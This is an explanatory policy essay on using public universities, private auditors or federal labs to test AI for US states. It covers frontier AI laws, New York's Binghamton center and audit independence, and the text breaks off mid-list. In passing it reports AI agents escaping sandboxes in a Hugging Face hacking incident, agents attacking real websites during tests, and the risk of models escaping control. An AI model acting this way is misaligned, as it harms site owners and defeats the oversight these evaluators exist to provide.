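# Public Universities as Independent Evaluators of AI for State Governments

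## What states need tested and what a public university is

One proposal in US state policy is to use public universities as independent evaluators of artificial intelligence. A state would direct or pay its own universities to test AI systems and check their makers' claims, instead of relying on the companies, private auditors or the federal government. New York opened a center for this purpose at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York, in November 2026.

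States write laws for AI companies and buy their products, and in either role they may be unable to check what the companies tell them. California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to publish plans for managing severe risks. But the law firm Akerman, writing shortly before the Illinois governor signed that state's law, found no clear mechanism in California or New York for verifying that a developer follows its own plan. An agency that buys an AI product has a similar problem if it has only the vendor's accuracy figures, computed on the vendor's data, and no staff who could reproduce them.

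### Three kinds of testing

Frontier testing checks the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and probes the safeguards meant to contain them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example of such work by an outside evaluator. METR, a nonprofit, had deep access to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and judged how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its top-level conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but a state official who reads the assessment has to take much of it on trust.

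Procurement testing examines a system that a state agency buys or runs, in the setting where the agency uses it. Suppose a labor department is considering a tool that flags unemployment claims as probable fraud. A tester would run the tool on the state's own past claims, count how many honest claimants it flags, check whether it makes this error more often for people who filed in Spanish, and watch what caseworkers do once a flag appears. The tester needs the agency's data and some knowledge of its procedures, but no access to the developer's secrets. New York's LOADinG Act, which Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* mentions in passing, requires state agencies to inventory their automated decision tools, which gives the state a start on a list of systems to test.

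Consumer testing covers products that the public uses, and its results have to be comparable. A laboratory might ask every leading chatbot the same few hundred questions about medicine doses, once from an adult's account and once from a 14-year-old's, and publish the error rates side by side. It would have to repeat the test every few months because the products change. Much of this testing requires only an ordinary subscription.

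These jobs differ so much in the money, skills and access they require that an institution could be well suited to one and very poorly suited to another. Whether universities should test AI is therefore too broad a question to answer usefully without specifying the job.

### What a test or an audit can show

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by a stated method to learn what it can do, how it fails, or whether a claim about it is true. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison between systems, but they don't measure anything outside the task set. A high score may only mean that the training data included the questions, and a low score may understate what the system can do, since a more skilful tester might have got a better result.

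In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make a system misbehave, much as an attacker would. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but if every attempt fails, that shows only that the team did not find one with the access and time it had.

An audit checks a developer's conduct and claims against a stated standard. It may include evaluations, or it may consist only of reading documents and interviewing staff. An auditor can establish that a company did what it promised without establishing that the promise was adequate, so a company with a vague safety plan may pass more easily than one with a strict plan.

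### What the three state laws require

The laws are California's SB 53, signed in September 2025; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which reached its final form in March 2026; and Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026. All three share "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year.

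The three laws address extreme risks. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A benefits chatbot that gives wrong answers to thousands of people falls well outside this definition. The laws therefore create demand for frontier testing and leave procurement and consumer testing to other rules.

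A large developer in California must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, secures its models and uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarize its risk assessments and report how much third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that it used none. A large developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Under the penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, though the Attorney General would first have to learn of the breach.

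New York's legislature at first went further, passing a bill that included an audit duty. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), that duty disappeared after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* records that the maximum penalties also fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Unlike California, New York has a dedicated office with power to make rules, inside its Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. That office enforces some provisions and the Attorney General enforces others, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, according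 to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, compared with 15 days in California.

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds "no analog in California or New York law".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
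| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | New office and Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
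| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Sources | AGORA; Public.Law | Morrison Foerster; Davis Polk; PolicyRisk | Latham & Watkins |

The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to a job description for an outside evaluator. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees all materials "reasonably necessary" to the work, though the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure duties, describe any material deviations and assess internal controls. The developer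 publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The clause does not require the auditor to test a model. Illinois has added a check on whether companies keep their promises, but it has done little to settle who tests the models. The clause does not exclude a public university from serving as the auditor, provided the university can show the necessary competence and has no financial interest in the developer.

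Dunne (2026) says the three statutes appear to be a deliberate set, with California providing transparency, New York providing incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois providing audits. There is a reasonable case for stopping at transparency for now. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Published commitments at least give an evaluator something definite to check.

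The compute threshold is already becoming outdated. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, and the laws count those stages too. So one of the world's most capable models can fall outside the legal definition, and its developer then owes no transparency report for it. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify which models the law covers.

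### Independence, and from whom

Illinois's ban on financial interests addresses one way an evaluator can go wrong. *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) gives a fuller list. It is the current rulebook for audits of government programs, issued by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Its categories apply well to AI laboratories, though GAO did not write it with them in mind.

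The standards divide independence in two. Independence in fact, which GAO calls independence of mind, means that nothing compromises the evaluator's professional judgment. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider, knowing the circumstances, would have no cause to think otherwise. An evaluator needs both, since an honest report that nobody believes is of little use to a state. GAO then names seven threats, given here with examples from university life:

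- Self-interest: a financial or other stake sways the judgment. A laboratory may depend on one company's money, or a doctoral student may be negotiating for a job at the company whose model she is testing.
- Self-review: evaluators judge their own earlier work, as when the computer scientists who helped an agency build a chatbot are later asked to assess it.
- Bias: political, ideological or other convictions settle the answer in advance.
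- Familiarity: close or long relationships soften the findings. In a field where professors' former students staff the companies, this one is hard to avoid.
- Undue influence: outsiders press the evaluator by narrowing the scope, cutting the time or the funds, or threatening to hire somebody else.
- Management participation: the evaluator takes on decisions that belong to the body under review, for instance by voting on the committee that runs the program.
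- Structural threat: the evaluator's place within government, such as a position in the reporting line of the agency it examines, limits what it can do or report.

A conflict of interest may be individual or institutional. A professor who owns shares in a developer, or consults for it, has an individual conflict, and GAO's remedy is to take that person off the team. An institutional conflict, which is harder to resolve, arises when the university itself has the stake, because its endowment holds the shares or because the company is paying for a new computing building. GAO treats the units of an audit organization under common control as a single organization. If the same rule applied to a university, a gift to the engineering school would also create a conflict for a test by the school of public policy. Bringing in another organization to repeat part of the work would help. Under Illinois's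 rule, an endowment's shares in the developer look like a financial interest, but the Act does not define the term, and it is unclear whether a research gift would count.

GAO also distinguishes the party that orders an audit from the party responsible for its subject, and requires independence only from the latter. If Illinois or New York commissioned a state university to test a developer's model, the university's tie to the state would not impair its independence under this rule, because the developer is the party under examination. The same applies to a test of whether a vendor's product meets its contract. But a test of whether a state agency uses the product lawfully and well examines the agency, which is part of the same state as the university.

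### What makes a university public

A public university is one that a state has established in law and that answers to a board whose powers come from the state. How closely the university is tied to the state varies. Some universities are protected by the state constitution. California's gives the Regents of the University of California broad powers of self-government, which the legislature cannot take back by statute alone. New York's legislature, by contrast, created the State University of New York and can reshape it by ordinary law.

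Public universities also differ in how their boards are chosen. New York's governor appoints 15 of the State University's 18 trustees, with the consent of the state senate, whereas voters elect the regents of the University of Michigan. One way a government audit body can meet GAO's standard for structural independence is to have a head who answers to a statutory board and can be removed only by that board. Most of the board's members must be independently chosen and come from outside the organization under audit. A university board might meet these conditions on paper, but the director of a testing center would more likely answer to a dean or provost than to the board.

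"Public" describes who owns and governs a university, and is a poor guide to who pays for it. A large state university is funded by state appropriations, tuition, federal grants and private money, including gifts, endowment income, research contracts and licence fees. Appropriations go largely to teaching and general operations, and the legislature votes on them again in each budget. Federal agencies are the largest source of money for campus research. Students who pay tuition have no stake in how an AI test turns out, but they do not enrol to fund a testing laboratory. The other funders might care about a finding. States have also begun to use universities to host AI infrastructure. California's SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California for startups and researchers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure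 Law* (2025) describes.

A university differs from other state bodies most in its academic freedom, the principle that scholars choose their questions and publish their results without permission. The standard American version is the 1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure, agreed between the professors' association and an association of colleges. The principle depends largely on tenure, which protects professors from dismissal without cause, but a testing center would also employ engineers and research staff on fixed contracts, who lack that protection. The 1940 statement also leaves research done for pay to an understanding between the scholar and the university. A test commissioned by a state is likely to be paid research, so the freedom to publish an unwelcome result would depend heavily on the terms of the contract.

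## The case for public universities, and what New York has set up

When Governor Kathy Hochul launched New York's center in November 2026, she argued that the stakes are too high to take AI companies at their word, according to *Governor Hochul Declares NY Will Lead the Nation in AI Science* (2026), from the State University of New York (SUNY). Her argument is a reason for someone other than the developer to test a model, but the case for giving that job to a public university depends on several further premises.

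### Why a public university

Supporters usually start with the university's purpose. A developer wants its model to sell, and a private auditor wants the developer to hire it again. A state sets up a university to teach, do research and serve its residents, and the university earns nothing extra when a model passes. Its charter doesn't guarantee impartiality, because the people who run the test work in a laboratory with its own funders, but it does remove the most obvious motive for a favorable result.

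Public universities also have expertise in the subjects being tested. Testing an AI system often requires someone who knows the subject better than the system does, such as a pharmacist to grade a chatbot's advice on medicine doses or a microbiologist to judge whether a model's help with a pathogen is dangerous. A large public university already employs both. SUNY's 64 campuses include four academic health centers, a law school, a maritime college and a college of optometry, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), and the system also manages a federal energy laboratory. A specialist AI evaluator would have to find such experts for each test. But subject expertise helps most when the subject itself makes the testing difficult. In frontier testing, much of the difficulty lies in getting a model to show what it can do, a separate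 skill that few pharmacy professors have.

Every state has a public research university, and more than 95 percent of New Yorkers live within 30 miles of a SUNY campus. Being close by matters a lot for procurement testing, because the tester has to sit with caseworkers and handle records that the agency may be reluctant to send elsewhere. Distance is rarely a problem for frontier testing, since the tester reaches the model over a network.

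Academics are also supposed to publish. A company owns its internal results, and a client often owns a consultant's report, but scholars build careers on work that others can read and check. A state that commissioned a test from a university should therefore get a public record along with its answer. A skeptic might reply that this norm is not very reliable, because journals prefer new findings. A professor gets very little credit for running the same test a fourth time on new chatbots, and a test that finds nothing wrong may never be published. A testing center would have to pay people to do repetitive work and require them to release it, which is closer to how a public laboratory works than an academic department.

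In the long run, public universities could also increase the supply of evaluators. Tom Secunda, the main donor to New York's center, wants it to produce a "talent pipeline" as well as tools and standards. A doctoral student who spends three years testing models can go on to work for a state agency, an audit firm or a developer. States could use such people. New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). But many graduates will choose developers, which can pay far more, and the state will then have trained staff for the industry.

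A private evaluator could match a university on any one of these points by hiring a pharmacist, opening an office in Albany or promising to publish. The argument for universities is that the state already has an institution with all of these strengths and pays for part of it, so a testing program there should cost less than a new laboratory. The savings depend on whether the university's existing strengths are the ones the test requires.

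### Robbins's testing stations

Hollis Robbins, a literary scholar and former dean at the University of Utah, turned this case into a proposal in *Toward University AI Testing Stations* (December 2026). She argues that the public has no serious check on what chatbots tell it. People ask ChatGPT alone more than 2.5 billion questions a day. She grants that most of these are about how to word something, but users who want a fact have no reliable way to learn where the model got it. The companies hire experts to grade answers and to write the scoring guides that developers use in training, but they keep the results private.

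Robbins also thinks the companies are testing for the wrong thing. A language model is more likely to get a fact right when many pages of its training text mention it. A new study that changes the best treatment for a cancer may be only one page among billions, but a university oncologist probably knows about it. Paywalls make this worse, because models then learn about research from press releases and news stories, which tend to exaggerate, instead of from the papers. So a company can bring its model closer to the consensus while the model still lags behind the best current knowledge.

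Her remedy is a set of testing stations, with large public universities as the obvious hosts. Scholars would test AI models in their own fields and publish every result, including the failures. This is stricter than ordinary academic practice, in which authors decide which results to write up. She based the idea on the agricultural experiment stations where scientists tested fertilizer for American farmers in the nineteenth century.

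Legislators will ask why taxpayers should pay when the companies already employ experts. Robbins answers that the public would be buying comparisons, transparency and trustworthiness. This is sound economics because anyone can use a published comparison without paying, so few customers will fund one, and a developer has little reason to fund a test that its rival may win. Robbins adds that a company that has invested in accuracy benefits when buyers can recognize it, which she considers the best reason for companies to support the stations.

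Both points justify public money for comparisons, but a state could equally pay a nonprofit consumer laboratory to do them. Robbins's case for universities in particular rests on her premise about expertise. She is persuasive on cancer treatment or population statistics, where a specialist can say which answer is current. Where specialists disagree, a station would have to decide whose view counts as correct, and its scores would partly measure agreement with the people it had hired.

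She estimates that 35 to 40 percent of the world's knowledge comes from universities, but her evidence for this is thin. She invites readers to confirm the figure by asking their AI, even though her proposal is about unreliable chatbots. Her stronger evidence is that nearly all the tests that steered the industry came from universities. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford built ImageNet, a labeled image collection that shaped modern computer vision. A Princeton group wrote SWE-bench, a test of software repair whose scores the big developers publicize, and Berkeley students built Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. Of these universities, however, only Berkeley is public, and Arena has since become a company.

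Robbins leaves the methods and standards to be settled and remarks that this is not rocket science, though it may be the hard part. Developers can train on any questions a station publishes, so a station that releases everything will need new questions for each round and will have to show that they are as difficult as the old ones. She also notes that AI companies want universities' support in the coming battles over data centers. That might make the companies more cooperative, but a station would lose credibility if its university had just backed a developer's building application.

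The stations would do consumer testing. Robbins notes that calls for independent oversight have mostly been about safety and risk, and she wants universities to test the reliability of facts instead. New York has given its center a different job from the one she proposes.

### New York's center

The Center for AI Responsibility and Research began with a gift to Binghamton. On January 21, 2026, Hochul announced $30 million from donors led by Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million in research capital from SUNY. SUNY called the center the first independent AI research center at any public university in the country, which seems inconsistent with the Center for Human-Compatible AI's work on AI safety at Berkeley since 2016. Binghamton describes its center more modestly as "one of the nation's first" on its web page, *AI Responsibility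 and Research*.

Secunda's gift pays for the center's leadership, researchers and research, according to Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, while the public $25 million is for a building and equipment. In that document, the university still called the public money proposed and said it was advocating for state funds to build a permanent home. But the university's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) presents the whole $55 million as committed. By November the center also had some state operating support, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), a staff report on the news site FingerLakes1.

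At the founding, a private donor was to pay the staff and the state was to pay for the premises, roughly the reverse of what one would expect of a public evaluator. Secunda's fortune does not come from a frontier developer, which answers the most obvious objection. But the $30 million gift will run out, and the center will then have to seek more money.

On November 10 Hochul relaunched the project as a statewide body, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, or NYCAIRR. It is still based at Binghamton, but it is to bring together more than 80 researchers who will stay at their home institutions, mostly elsewhere. Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) describes the center as employing about 80 scientists, which seems unlikely given the funding announced. Spread over 80 people and five years, the gift comes to $75,000 per person a year, which would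 not usually cover a junior researcher's salary and benefits. Unless the state's operating support is large, most of the 80 will presumably be part-time affiliates.

Both interim directors come from private universities. Greg Morrisett is dean and vice provost of Cornell Tech, Cornell's graduate campus in New York City, and Jeannette Wing is executive vice president for research at Columbia. In January, SUNY promised an immediate national search for leadership, but the center opened ten months later under interim directors. Wing was a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research from 2013 to 2017, according to Columbia University's *Jeannette M. Wing*. She left that job nine years ago, so it is weak evidence of bias, and most people qualified to run such a center will have similar past ties. The center will still need a rule on such ties before it tests a Microsoft model.

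New York has in effect created a consortium hosted by a public university. This widens the pool of experts well beyond SUNY's faculty, but it weakens the argument from public ownership, because researchers at Columbia and Cornell Tech work for private employers with their own donors and research contracts.

The center's computing comes from Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York's research universities shared access to AI computers at SUNY's University at Buffalo. Hochul proposed it in January 2024 as a $400 million investment, as Route Fifty reported in *New York governor pledges to 'shape the trajectory' of AI development* (2024). The state contributed $275 million when the computing center was created, according to the Central New York Business Journal, and Hochul's office now describes Empire AI as a $500 million public-private initiative. Besides SUNY, the members include the City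 University of New York, Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the Flatiron Institute, a private research institute. Secunda, who leads the donors paying for the center's staff, is also one of Empire AI's philanthropic backers and chairs its board.

Empire AI's members use its computers for scientific research. Early projects modeled chemical interactions, explored ways to detect disease and traced how hate speech spreads online. Binghamton had ten approved projects by February 2026. Model testers will have to share the computers with this kind of work. Hochul has promised the highest computing power outside the private sector, but how much testing it can support depends on which models the center tests and how.

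NYCAIRR's stated tasks include evaluating the safety, security and operation of the most advanced models, and developing tools, measurements and standards that other researchers and policymakers can use. It will also train researchers, supply evidence for policy decisions, and pursue scientific uses of AI in fields such as medicine and infrastructure. The state plans to recruit nationally in areas including the mathematical limits of AI, the formal verification of software, hardware security, biosecurity and the inner workings of models.

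The directors give more concrete examples. Morrisett wants ways to stop AI agents from escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, as agents did in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He also wants better ways to evaluate the guardrails that companies install. Wing is concerned about swarms of agents that act without control. In remarks to Politico quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), she asks how anyone could detect in advance that a swarm will do harm, and then prevent it.

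These are research problems, and better tests will depend on solving them. But a state official who has to judge a developer's safety plan in January cannot wait for new techniques. The university's page lists the center's primary focus as technical innovation in AI safety and security, recruitment of talent to Binghamton, and close ties with Empire AI. Testing is not on that list, though the governor's November announcement led with it.

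In January, Hochul spoke of giving New Yorkers confidence in AI "particularly in public sector applications", which suggests procurement testing, but by November the main subject was frontier systems. The January emphasis suited Binghamton better if the argument for public universities is strongest where the tester needs local access and expertise in the subject.

The university also expects the center to attract talent and investment to the region. Most campus research centers have a similar aim, and it is usually harmless, but it gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the industry it tests.

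### What the center has not yet made public

In late November 2026, Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* had four entries: the governor's two announcements, the university's account of the gift, and an item about an AI conference. The center had announced no test results, no agreement with a developer on access to its models, and no conflict-of-interest rules of its own. It had launched only a few weeks earlier, so the lack of results is unsurprising. The access terms and conflict rules matter sooner because they will affect how much anyone can trust the first results.

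To examine a closed model with its safeguards removed, a tester needs either the developer's consent or a legal power to compel access. Because the RAISE Act no longer includes the audit duty, the center will probably have to rely on consent. Without an agreement, it can test products that any customer can buy and models that developers release for download. That would allow a good deal of useful work, but it would fall short of METR's examination at Anthropic.

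The center's ties to industry could create conflicts of interest. The university says the center will collaborate with industry on projects that fit its mission, and it planned an invitation-only meeting for November 12 to 14 that would include industry partners, according to Binghamton University's *Fall Summit*. Engineering faculties often work with companies, and testers have to talk to developers to get access. The university has not said whether a company may sponsor research at the center while the center is testing that company's model. New York's ethics law covers SUNY employees but not professors at Columbia or Cornell Tech, so a rule for all 80 researchers would have to come from the center.

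The center's role in enforcing the RAISE Act is also unclear. Hell Gate reported that the center's researchers would assess the safety frameworks companies submit once the Act takes effect. In the Politico report that Slashdot quotes, Hochul's office only "hopes" they will. The FingerLakes1 report describes the center as working, at the state's request, with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul proposed that office in January, according to the National Law Review, and it is now opening the portal where large developers register under the Act.

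The state has not published a formal agreement between the center and DIGIT, so it is unclear who can request a review, whether the center may publish its findings, and whether DIGIT must respond to unfavorable ones. Any researcher can already criticize a published framework. An official role would add something if it let the center see what a company had redacted, or if it required the state to act on the center's criticism.

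### Other states' arrangements

California turned to universities earlier, mainly for advice. In September 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that directed the state to study the development, use and risks of AI and called for a partnership with Berkeley and Stanford to assess the effects of generative AI. Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024, then asked outside experts how the state should govern frontier models. Scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, led the group. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and more third-party evaluation, and SB 53 followed much of this advice.

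The California group helped decide what the state should ask of developers, but it did not test their models. Such advice draws on a university's broad expertise and requires no access to confidential information, so it is far easier to arrange than a testing program. But the state still needs a way to check whether a particular claim is true.

Mississippi has its university students build AI tools. In February 2026 the state's AI Innovation Hub announced Procurii, a chatbot built by a team from Mississippi State University (Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services, *The Mississippi AI Innovation Hub and MSU Students Power the Future*, 2026). Retirements had left the technology department's purchasing staff short of people who knew the rules. The chatbot, which the students developed in a test environment on Amazon's cloud, answers the staff's questions from official documents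 and cites its sources. The project is sensible and gives the students experience that would be useful to an evaluator. But if the state later wanted to know how often Procurii gets a purchasing rule wrong, Mississippi State would be a poor choice to evaluate it, because it would be reviewing its own work.

Utah turned to a nonprofit rather than its universities. Its Office of AI Policy, which opened in 2024, spent a year working with the Aspen Institute's policy academy on a framework for evaluating the state's AI tools. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in StateScoop's *Utah partnered with a nonprofit to boost its AI governance* that the office had not decided whether to adopt the framework formally. The office had already written templates for assessing a tool's risks before deployment, and procurement checklists for asking vendors how they built their systems and whether anyone has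 tested them for bias. It has since begun trying out frameworks with partners including state agencies in Maine and South Carolina and the Mila research institute in Montreal.

Utah's choice suggests that a state can get a usable method without a university center, and probably much sooner. But a checklist depends on the vendor's answers. If a vendor says it tested for bias and found none, someone still has to run the system on Utah's own cases to check.

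## The case for accredited private evaluators and for federal testing

A federal laboratory, or a company or nonprofit that only tests AI, could run a vendor's system on Utah's own cases instead of a university. Private evaluators and federal laboratories already test frontier AI, which gives them an initial advantage over most universities in that work.

### A market of private evaluators

The first argument for private evaluators is experience. A team that tests frontier models all year keeps its tools and unpublished questions, and remembers what went wrong last time. A private employer can also pay salaries closer to those of the developers it tests and move staff onto a new model the week it arrives. A public university usually hires on a public pay scale, and many of its researchers are doctoral students who also have to finish a thesis.

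Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest research case for such a market in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that making developers publish more will not be enough, because much of what matters for safety is legitimately secret and takes an expert to interpret. Someone outside the company has to see the secret material and report a conclusion that others can rely on, as a financial auditor does with a company's books. They want private for-profit and nonprofit organizations to do this, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments being expert and fast enough.

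Their auditor would examine the whole company as well as its models, including models used only internally, defenses against theft, and how managers make safety decisions. The auditor would also keep watching after the report came out, since a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At level one, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level two requires the auditor to see more non-public information and to consider the company as a whole. At level four, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they put the best current practice at level one, so even the best private audits then relied heavily on information from the developer. They recommended that the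 leading developers move to level two soon, and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes these audits. They know the work firsthand, and some of their employers would gain if a law required audits. Other authors hold university posts. The paper also favors consortia and subcontracting where one auditor lacks the expertise, so a university's microbiologists could contribute to a private audit without the university running it.

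### California's two laws

California has begun to build such a market. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. The registry covers audits of whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. An independent verification organization is an auditor that the state has also recognized for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called such bodies "effectively super-auditors" in its analysis of an earlier draft of SB 813.

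The act gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application rules and designation criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*). It sets no deadline for the first designation, although The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the state must certify organizations by that date.

An applicant will have to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess risks and explain its measurements, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the party it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organization that consider failings such as false statements, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Each designated organization will report every year to the agency and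 the legislature on its methods and on any funding change that bears on its independence.

The developer may pay its assessor market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. It doesn't have to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. The act gives developers one modest reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit to a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

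SB 813 allows academic institutions to apply for designation as auditors, so a University of California laboratory could apply on the same terms as a company. The bill's conflict rules might be easier to satisfy than Illinois's ban on financial interests, because they only require the state agency to consider whether financial relationships affect the organization's judgment. A university that accepts research gifts from AI companies could plausibly satisfy them.

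According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the agency must establish the registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the compliance audits it covers. A university center would presumably also have to register to conduct them.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a California regime while national and international standards were still developing. This concern is reasonable because a state can easily write an immature method into its rules. To limit this risk, SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to revise them as the technology changes. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

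### The expert group's answer

Newsom also asked a group of experts what should count as an adequate audit and whether California should require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. He made the request after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. By October more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to a CalMatters story in the Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All* (2026).

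California's Government Operations Agency released a report on November 18, 2026. Its four outside advisers were Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends letting the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

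*What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026) collects favorable reactions to the report. In it, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, lists mandatory embedded evaluators first among the report's proposals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praises the report but points out that it leaves the legislature to decide who pays and who selects the verification organizations. Those choices largely determine whom an evaluator has to please.

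The legislature may take them up soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on independent verification from January. On December 7 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would place outside auditors in the major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). If the bill passes, California's voluntary market will have guaranteed customers.

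### Who pays the private evaluator

In a market where developers hire their own evaluators, the evaluators may hold back criticism. Bauer-Kahan, who backed both of the September laws, told CalMatters that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". She asked what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid a fee. The Next Web reported that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, provided free by OpenAI, to investigate the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face. Few nonprofits or university laboratories could replace a contribution of that size from their own budgets. The model METR used also came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. None of this shows that METR softened its findings.

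People also move between the two sides. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published the report, one writer had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also give evaluators a reason to favor possible future employers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, disclosure of financial relationships, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies.

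Garcia and Siegel Singh go further in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). They would let private firms do the testing but stop developers from choosing them. The arrangement would work in four steps:

1. Congress creates a clearinghouse, with direct government oversight of the firms that audit AI.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors against minimum standards, which keeps out firms that would compete by being lenient or cheap.
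3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and help new ones enter the field.
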